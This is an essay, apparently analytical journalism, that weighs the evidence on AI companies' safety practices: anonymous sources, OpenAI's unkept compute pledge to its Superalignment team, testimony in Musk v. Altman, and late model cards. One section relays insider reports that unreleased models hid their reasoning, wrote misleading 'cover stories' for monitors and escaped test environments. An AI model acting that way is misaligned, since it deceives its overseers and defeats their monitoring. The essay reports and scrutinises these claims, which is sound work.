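OpenAI presumably lost something by dropping the model, since it was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. The story is therefore good evidence that internal tests could stop a release in 2026. It isn't evidence about 2024, and it doesn't show how many other models with doubtful results were released on time. The decision also helped OpenAI somewhat, because it came after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving.

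Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on a model that OpenAI never released, and OpenAI itself chose the standard for passing them. Jain compared the model with the previous one, so a reader would also need to know how often the previous model deceived its users. Customers cannot use a model whose launch was cancelled, but the company's own staff may still be able to. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe in both settings.

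### The Axios report on unreleased models

Two months later, on 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" told Mills that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

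Neither company denied any of this in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The company also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills published no test results. Without them, "difficult to control" could mean that a model broke out of its test environment once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, which would call for very different responses. Some of her supporting evidence is public, but not all of it concerns whether people can control the models. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but this shows only how capable the model is. The Hugging Face break-in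 is more relevant, because unreleased models escaped a test in that case and outsiders have looked into it. Anthropic's head of alignment research had also written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", so the worry is real and reaches senior staff. But readers still have to rely on people they can't identify for accounts of how badly the newest models behave in tests.

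### What a count of sources is worth

Three sources spoke to the Post, eight to the Financial Times and more than two dozen to Axios, but the stories did not become more reliable in that proportion. Statisticians who average several estimates with related errors use a simple formula for how many independent estimates they are worth. If there are *n* sources and the correlation between any two sources' errors is *r*, the effective number is

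*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.5, three sources count as 1.5 independent ones, eight as about 1.8 and twenty-four as about 1.9, and the total never reaches 2 however many people the reporter calls. With a correlation of 0.1, the same numbers of sources count as 2.5, 4.7 and 7.3. Nobody knows the correlation for any of these stories, and the formula is only a rough guide to testimony.

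The correlation may well have been high in the OpenAI stories. Few people can have had direct knowledge of GPT-4o's preparedness tests, and those who did worked together under the same deadline. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left in the six months before the Fortune article, according to Kahn and colleagues, so reporters could draw on a large group of former colleagues with similar grievances. Some of the same people may have spoken to the Post, the Journal and Fortune. The Post reported a single week and Fortune nine days, which is mildly reassuring because people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same figure.

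Anonymous sources may also share motives that bias their accounts, though not all in the same direction. Safety staff who lost an argument over a launch date may remember the tests as worse than they were, and anyone who wants a bigger safety budget benefits from an alarming story. But current employees usually own a stake in the company and risk their jobs by talking. The motives of Axios's sources are even harder to judge, because a claim that a model is too powerful to release can be a sincere warning and also flatters the company that built it. The most useful anonymous source in these stories was the preparedness representative, who confirmed the one-week testing period even though his interests ran against the critics'.

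The number of sources a story needs also depends on the claim. One honest person who ran the GPT-4o tests could establish that they took a week. A claim about what "many employees" believe is closer to an opinion poll, and two dozen people are a small sample when OpenAI alone had close to 1,800 employees in late 2024. The sample is also self-selected, because the people who fear a model most are the most likely to call a reporter or to answer when one calls.

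Newspapers seldom publish how many of the people they approached disagreed or saw nothing wrong. If eight out of ten people criticized OpenAI's testing, that would be strong evidence of a general decline, but eight out of eighty could reflect just a few unhappy teams.

Repetition can make the number of sources look even larger. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) appeared within hours of the Financial Times story and repeated its claim without adding any sources, as did City AM and others. A later timeline in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* credits the Financial Times but lists the reduction in testing under 10 April 2025, roughly the date of the article. The eight sources had described a change over about two years, between GPT-4 and o3.

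## Named former staff on the computing power promised to a safety team

Most of the people who described OpenAI's shortened tests were anonymous. OpenAI had also promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI. The first public complaint about that promise came from Jan Leike, who helped lead the research and wrote under his own name. Anonymous colleagues later provided the figures.

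### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that developers then made models behave partly by having people judge their answers, and that this would stop working once models became much smarter than those people. The team had four years to find a better method. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it could be trusted, and have it work on the rest of the problem. Running such a researcher on a large scale would take a great deal of computing power, or "compute".

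OpenAI stated the pledge twice, in slightly different words. Just after introducing the team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment". It expected many teams to contribute, and wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

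That summer, Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go to the team "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He also told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "secured" covered everything OpenAI could already use or had ordered. He said the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might later scale up a method and use much of it.

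Descriptions of the pledge soon left out these qualifications. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Wiblin introduced the pledge as 20% of the company's "computational resources", without the words "secured to date". Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

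### Leike's posts and Fortune's sources

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). He also complained more broadly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He gave no figures and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

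By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept the promise. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made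 the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's support and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the six had settled on a story together. If the shortage did begin in the summer of 2023, the falling-out in November can't have caused it.

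### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

That summer five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered yes, writing that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The senators' wording allowed the company to reply without giving the actual percentage.

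On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company", a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Leike had also said in interviews that the compute was not reserved for a single team, which supports Altman on that point. But the July 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI had distinguished from its work on the safety of current products, and Altman's wording would let both count toward the 20%.

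The difference could be large. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That 20% is unrelated to the pledge, but under Altman's wording OpenAI could count the monitoring towards the pledge even if none of that compute went to research on superintelligence.

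William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, backed Leike in September 2024. He told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*), but he gave no figure either.

### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026, a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz finally gave a figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The newsletter writer thezvi quoted these passages in *OpenAI #16*. The newsletter Tech Brew shortened the account to 1–2% "on the oldest hardware", which implies that all of the team's compute, not just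 most of it, was on the oldest machines.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is the reporters' paraphrase, and they do not identify in the passage who recounted the conversation. Leike did speak to them on the record about the announcement, which he called "a pretty effective retention tool". The reporters estimated that a fifth of OpenAI's compute might have been worth more than a billion dollars.

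The article's note that OpenAI "disputes this" follows a sentence about researchers who believed that the company was saving its better chips for profitable work, so it isn't clear that OpenAI also disputed the figure of 1 to 2 per cent. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" responded that the alignment team still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. That may well be true of 2026, but it doesn't contradict an account of what a different team received in 2023 and early 2024.

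### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, where a unit is some fixed number of chips. The pledge could mean that the team would have 20 units at all times for four years. It could also mean a fixed amount of computing, equal to what 20 units do in one year. Spread evenly over four years, that would be the equivalent of 5 units running continuously. Kahn's source mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

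If OpenAI's total computing power grows, a fixed number of units becomes a smaller share of it. For illustration, the table assumes that the total doubled each year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800. It also includes the popular version of the pledge, a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in each of the four years | Share of OpenAI's total | Does 1–2% in the first year break it? |
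|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% throughout | Yes |
| 20 units in use at all times | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | Yes |
| 20 units' worth, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% | Yes |
| 20 units' worth, mostly in the last year | 1–2 for three years, then 14–17 | 1–2%, 0.5–1%, 0.25–0.5%, then about 2% | No |

The team existed for about ten months, so what it received can only be compared with the first year of the pledge. If the total was 100 units, 1 to 2 per cent was 1 to 2 units. That is at most a tenth of what the team would have had with 20 units in constant use, and between a fifth and two fifths of what it would have had with 5. Even fast growth during those months would not easily have brought the team up to the pledged amount. OpenAI's total would have had to reach 250 units before it dissolved the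 team for 2 per cent to equal 5 units, and 500 for 1 per cent to do so.

The gap could be wider because Leike's definition of "secured" included chips on order. OpenAI may have had far fewer than 100 units running in 2023, and the 1 to 2 per cent would then be a share of that smaller total. However, OpenAI could not hand over chips that had yet to arrive, which would excuse a slow start. If the four people were counting chips, the old hardware would also widen the gap, because an old chip does less work than a new one.

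The full four years look better for OpenAI. If its compute doubled every year, the company would have 1,500 units' worth over the period (100 + 200 + 400 + 800), and the promised 20 units' worth would be only 1.3% of that. A steady 1% to 2%, continued by whichever teams took over the research, would supply 15 to 30 units' worth and could therefore meet the weaker form of the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI may still be able to say truthfully that it spent the amount it pledged, even though it gave the original team very little of it.

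Still, a reader in July 2023 is unlikely to have taken "dedicating 20%" to mean about 1% of the computing power the company would use over the next four years. The reading in which 20 units are in constant use best fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The refused requests

A possible innocent explanation for the low share is that a new team of about 25 people didn't yet have enough experiments to fill a fifth of OpenAI's machines, and the company planned to provide more once the team needed them. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that he didn't think any existing methods were ready "to just be run at scale".

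According to Kahn's sources, the team repeatedly asked for more computing power and managers refused, while it was still far below the promised 20%. The repeated requests suggest that the team had work to run. It published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Refusals alone would prove little, because flex requests are by definition for more than a team's budget, and other teams presumably had requests refused too. Kahn doesn't report how many requests the team made or how large they were. But a company that meant to provide 20%, or even 5%, in the first year would have raised the team's regular budget or granted the extra requests until it reached that share, and if the sources are right, OpenAI did neither.

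Murati's reported remark to Leike that the commitment had never been realistic is stronger evidence. If she said this, there was probably no plan to leave most of the compute for the fourth year, because an executive following such a plan would have told him to wait. But she may have meant only the popular version of the pledge, a fifth of all the company's compute.

OpenAI could also argue that other teams used the missing compute on the same problem. Those teams would have had to use 3 or 4 units in the first year to bring the total to 5, and 18 or 19 to bring it to 20. Leike had expected other teams to join once there were methods worth scaling up, so it is hard to see what they would have used so much compute for in the first ten months. He was also well placed to know about such work, yet he complained of a shortage.

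OpenAI probably fell well short of its pledge in the first year, under any reading that required it to provide the compute at a steady rate. The evidence doesn't show whether the company will have met the weakest reading of the pledge by July 2027.

### What Leike's name adds

Readers know how Leike got his information: he led the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got. They don't have to rely on a phrase like "familiar with the matter". Colleagues could also contradict him in public. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to his posts by thanking him and describing their approach to safety, and Kahn quotes nothing from them that disputes the shortage. When Leike posted, OpenAI's exit papers still threatened the equity of former staff who criticised it.

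Because he spoke under his own name, readers can also compare his statements over time. In 2023 he told Wiblin that the pledge showed OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem". His later complaint meant admitting that he had vouched for a promise that was not kept, which makes the complaint somewhat more believable.

Leike spoke under his own name, but he did not give a percentage. Calculating one requires the team's allocation, which he knew, and the company's total, which fewer people are likely to have known precisely. The figure of 1 to 2 per cent comes from four unnamed people, some of whom may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier. One of Kahn's sources had already mentioned "1% or 2%" in 2024, as an example of how OpenAI might interpret the pledge. That source may have had the real share in mind, or the number may have been circulating among former colleagues. Either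 way, the six sources in one article and four in the other probably provide much weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses would. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would be far better evidence than any of these accounts.

Several of the critics now compete with OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose memos the magazine also used, had both left to found their own AI companies. People at a rival benefit when OpenAI looks careless, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from the same small group of safety researchers. Leike's posts came before he announced his new job, so they are less open to this objection than his "retention tool" remark, which he made after almost two years at Anthropic. Readers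 can allow for Leike's interest because they know about it, but they don't know whether the New Yorker's four sources work for a competitor, for OpenAI or for neither.

Murati has since started an AI company too, so she may gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But if she confirmed what she reportedly told Leike, she would also be admitting her own part in withholding the compute, which would make her a more convincing witness than most of the people who have spoken so far.

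## Sworn testimony and formal complaints

Mira Murati answered questions about OpenAI under oath in a pretrial deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Her answer about a safety review attracted the most notice. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no".

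Keach Hagey had reported what seems to be the same episode in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In her account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade to GPT-4, and the company's top lawyer told Murati he had said no such thing. In the lawsuit, Murati gave her account under her own name, and OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge it.

### What a lawsuit adds and how it distorts

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges over testimony in civil lawsuits, so the oath is probably a weaker check than the cross-examination and discovery that come with it. In cross-examination, an opponent who has read the documents and wants to find a mistake can ask how the witness knows what they claim. In discovery, each side can demand the other's records and subpoena outsiders for theirs, including private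 messages from long before the lawsuit.

Lawyers use these powers to win, though, so they ask about what the legal claim requires. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. OpenAI (2025) said in its court answer that Musk had quit because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused to give him control. Safety came into the case only as part of the mission. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. A lawyer in such a case has much more reason to ask whether Altman lied than to ask how many days testers had with GPT-4o.

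### Sutskever's memo under cross-examination

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI board member, sent the board's three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought the board should dismiss Altman. It did so in November, but Altman returned a few days later. Lawyers for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, and long excerpts are public in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

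Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. It still became Exhibit 19, so discovery can bring out documents that a careful insider has kept from reporters. But lawyers have to request the right documents. Sutskever had also written a memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had not received it, Sutskever's lawyer replied that Molo's side had never requested it.

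OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo asking where each allegation came from. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the other people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

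One section of the memo, which Sutskever titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", bears directly on safety. The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. Jason was Jason Kwon, OpenAI's lawyer in Hagey's account. The screenshots in this section also came from Murati. Sutskever had not talked to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Eddy asked if he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he answered. He added that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, but no facts that changed his view.

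On this point, the memo and Murati's deposition amount to one witness. Eddy exposed that overlap in a few minutes, while readers of an anonymous story could only have guessed at it. The evidence is still fairly good, because Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her and the screenshots date from before the lawsuit. But a false statement about whether a model needed a review does not prove that the model skipped the review. Molo contended at the trial that it did, and Eddy's question hinted that it might not have, but neither lawyer was giving evidence.

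The deposition also recorded Sutskever's interests. He has founded a competing company, which gives him a reason to harm OpenAI. He also has reasons to protect it: he still has a financial stake in OpenAI that has grown in value since he left, though his lawyer would not let him say how large it was, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

News reports of testimony can be imprecise. Republic World reported that Sutskever told the trial he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. But in the deposition he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. A year spent gathering evidence would make him look more like a campaigner than a witness.

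### What the jury heard

The *Musk v. Altman* trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. From 4 May anyone could listen live (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026), so the public no longer depended entirely on the quotations reporters chose.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studying the risks of artificial general intelligence, testified that the company had shifted from research towards products and that she learned at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. She left because she saw no other job there in which she could do the same work, and said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without that work. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reported her testimony, also says she learned then that the Superalignment team would be dissolved. OpenAI had dissolved that team in May, so either the witness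 or the reporter conflated the two events. Her testimony is good evidence that OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team and of how one employee saw the decision, but both were easy to learn without a trial.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, knew what he had told the board, which outsiders did not. In a video deposition she described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behaviour, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Helen Toner, another of those directors, also testified by video about the decision and described a pattern of behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). The directors complained mainly about honesty, which is compatible with OpenAI's own account. In March 2024 the company said that a law firm hired by its new board had found a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the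 dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that inquiry. But a breakdown of trust is also a safety problem if directors can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews.

Both sides used testimony from McCauley and Murati. Musk's side had used it to portray Altman as untruthful. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI finished its case by playing recorded testimony from both women to show that the company's leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. Jurors who had seen only one side's clips would have formed a very different idea of what either woman thought.

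Musk's lawyers also paid expert witnesses, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who charged $5,000 an hour and listed dangers of AI in general. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that the lawyers still had to connect his concerns to specific decisions by OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, had earned at least $300,000 from the case by the time he testified. Molo asked him to assume that a nonprofit's chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer said the board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is not evidence that the assumed events happened.

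### OpenAI's answers and the verdict

Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Tech Brew reported that his lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Several witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", Joshua Achiam, disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. Achiam recalled Musk calling him a "jackass" in an exchange about commitment to AI safety at a company meeting (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). On cross-examination he acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. Newspapers rarely manage to print such a figure beside a company's defence, though it doesn't make Achiam wrong.

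Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive document had appeared after two weeks of testimony. The judge said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

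The court therefore did not decide whether Altman misled his colleagues or whether any model skipped a review. The verdict neither clears OpenAI's safety record nor confirms the testimony about it. The testimony did have effects outside the courtroom. By mid-May the House Oversight Committee had opened an inquiry, and Republican state attorneys general wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review Altman's investments, not the company's testing.

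### The complaint to the SEC

The SEC had already heard about OpenAI from insiders. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements:

- made no exception, in their ban on disparagement, for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
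- made staff give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations, and the agency has treated making employees waive whistleblower rewards as a breach. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, which is privately held, as OpenAI is, $225,000 for using such a waiver.

The exit papers Vox published two months earlier support the allegation about rewards. They do not support the other two allegations, because they include an exception for government agencies. The whistleblowers may have been describing older papers or different contracts. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

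The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI. It investigates in private and doesn't normally announce that it has dropped a case, so its silence could mean that it found nothing, was satisfied by OpenAI's changes or never pursued the matter. The complaint had more visible results in Congress, where Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, pressed OpenAI about its contracts and in May 2025 introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

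### The Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024 a Senate judiciary subcommittee heard four former insiders, including Toner and the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders. Toner spoke mostly about how seriously the companies took the goal of building artificial general intelligence and what rules Congress should write. Saunders complained about the safety team's resources. He also alleged that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

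Saunders's testimony is credible because it is a crime to lie knowingly to a congressional inquiry and he was describing systems he had used himself. He did not say that anyone had stolen a model. OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, so nobody with access to the company's security records could challenge or support his account there. In court, OpenAI could have cross-examined him, and his side could have demanded the access logs. The senators could have sought those records too, but the subcommittee does not appear to have published any finding on whether he was right, and his statement remains one engineer's account.

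### The India test

One allegation about OpenAI's safety reviews has come out through several of these channels. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was not yet public. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

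This was second-hand, like much of Sutskever's memo. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it under his own name, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior approval. Until then, a careful reader would have been justified in believing Shaw, since he spoke for the company that ran the test and a precise denial is risky if it is false.

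Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence in the sequence, because the company had access to the facts and nothing to gain by contradicting its own spokesman. It also shows that even a specific corporate denial may be unreliable. A spokesman usually depends on what colleagues tell him, and may have no more direct knowledge of the events than the source he is contradicting.

Hagey reported in 2025 that an employee had stopped one of OpenAI's independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the breach, which neither Altman nor Brockman had brought up in the meeting. The New Yorker identified the director as McCauley in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes. The magazine also quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher then at OpenAI, who said of the missed review, "It just was kind of completely ignored." Hilton's remark gives some support to Kokotajlo's claim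 that nobody acted on the breach, though that claim is less well established than the test itself.

The magazine and newspaper accounts of the hallway conversation may both come from McCauley. She would know whether Altman had told her about the test, but not why he hadn't. He may have concealed it, or thought it was Microsoft's mistake and too small to mention. A message Altman wrote about the test before that board meeting would help settle the question.

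People in India were already using an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board had not approved, during part of the model's six months of testing. Critics had compared those six months favorably with the few days of testing for o3.

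## Checks of the public record on late and missing model documentation

Microsoft's spokesman could deny the India test because almost nobody outside the two companies could check. Publication dates are much easier for outsiders to check, and no insider has to take a risk. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April.

The table lists the main cases from 2025 and 2026. "White House" refers to the 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new model. "Seoul" refers to companies' 2024 promises to publish a safety framework and be open about their testing.

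| Case | Released or due | Document published | Gap in days | Promise at stake | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Not known exactly | White House | None known |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | White House, Seoul | Card was "forthcoming"; first version was "experimental" |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card planned | – | White House | "Not a frontier model" |
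| xAI, safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 | xAI's own deadline, Seoul | None known |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Between 17 July and 17 November 2025 | Under five months | Seoul | None known |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 | Google's safety framework | It ran on a model Google had already evaluated |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 28 | SB 53 | None known |
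| Meta, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode | April 2026 | 3 June 2026 | Up to 56 | Meta's promise of safety reports, SB 53 | None known |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. Fortune (2025) reported only that OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a research tool, came weeks after the launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no card for Grok 4 on 17 July. One must have appeared by 17 November, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to it. The release date for Grok 4.20 comes from an AI CERTS blog post, *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, and the card's date is the one printed on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Companies revise these documents, so xAI may have posted an earlier version. If it didn't, and if Grok 4.20 counts as a new frontier model, the card was four weeks late under SB 53.

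The measured length of a delay can depend on which deadline is used. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version. Wiggers (2025) reported this in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, after the Midas Project noticed. The delay was 102 days from that deadline, but about six months from the one that xAI and the other companies had accepted in Seoul.

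A late model card doesn't prove that the testing was late. Google told Fortune in early April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that only the documentation was still to come, which may well be true. The delay is still harmful, because outsiders can't object to a weak test until the public is already using the model. Of the late cards with known dates, GPT-4o's took the longest. OpenAI published it 87 days after the model's launch in 2024.

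### The lawmakers' letter to Google

In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the letter, as published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google had promised in Seoul to disclose how outsiders such as governments took part in its testing. The lawmakers complained that the model card had appeared "a month later" (the gap was 22 days) and lacked any substantive detail about external evaluations. They wanted Google to set a timeline for future safety reports.

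The complaint about outside testers was the stronger of the two. The first card mentioned none, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them. Fortune (2025) reported that the card was six pages long and quoted a governance expert who called it "meager".

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Its spokesperson told TIME that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI" (Britain's AI Security Institute), and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google had not named the institute in its model card, and did so to a reporter five months after the release. The statement doesn't establish whether the institute tested the model before 25 March, or explain the 22 days.

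Google published the model card and safety results for its next major model, Gemini 3, when it released the model, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to this improvement.

### Which releases count

Most of the excuses depend on what counts as a release. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental" and released a "Preview" on 16 April, the same day as the model card. The card was on time if only the Preview counts as a release. But the public could already use the March version, and PauseAI describes the two as essentially the same. "Experimental" describes how finished the company thinks a model is, which has little to do with how many people are exposed to it.

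OpenAI has a better case on GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025), although OpenAI had also said that it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI therefore probably didn't break its commitment, though it did depart from custom. Google could not use the same defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised the model as ahead of its competitors by "meaningful margins".

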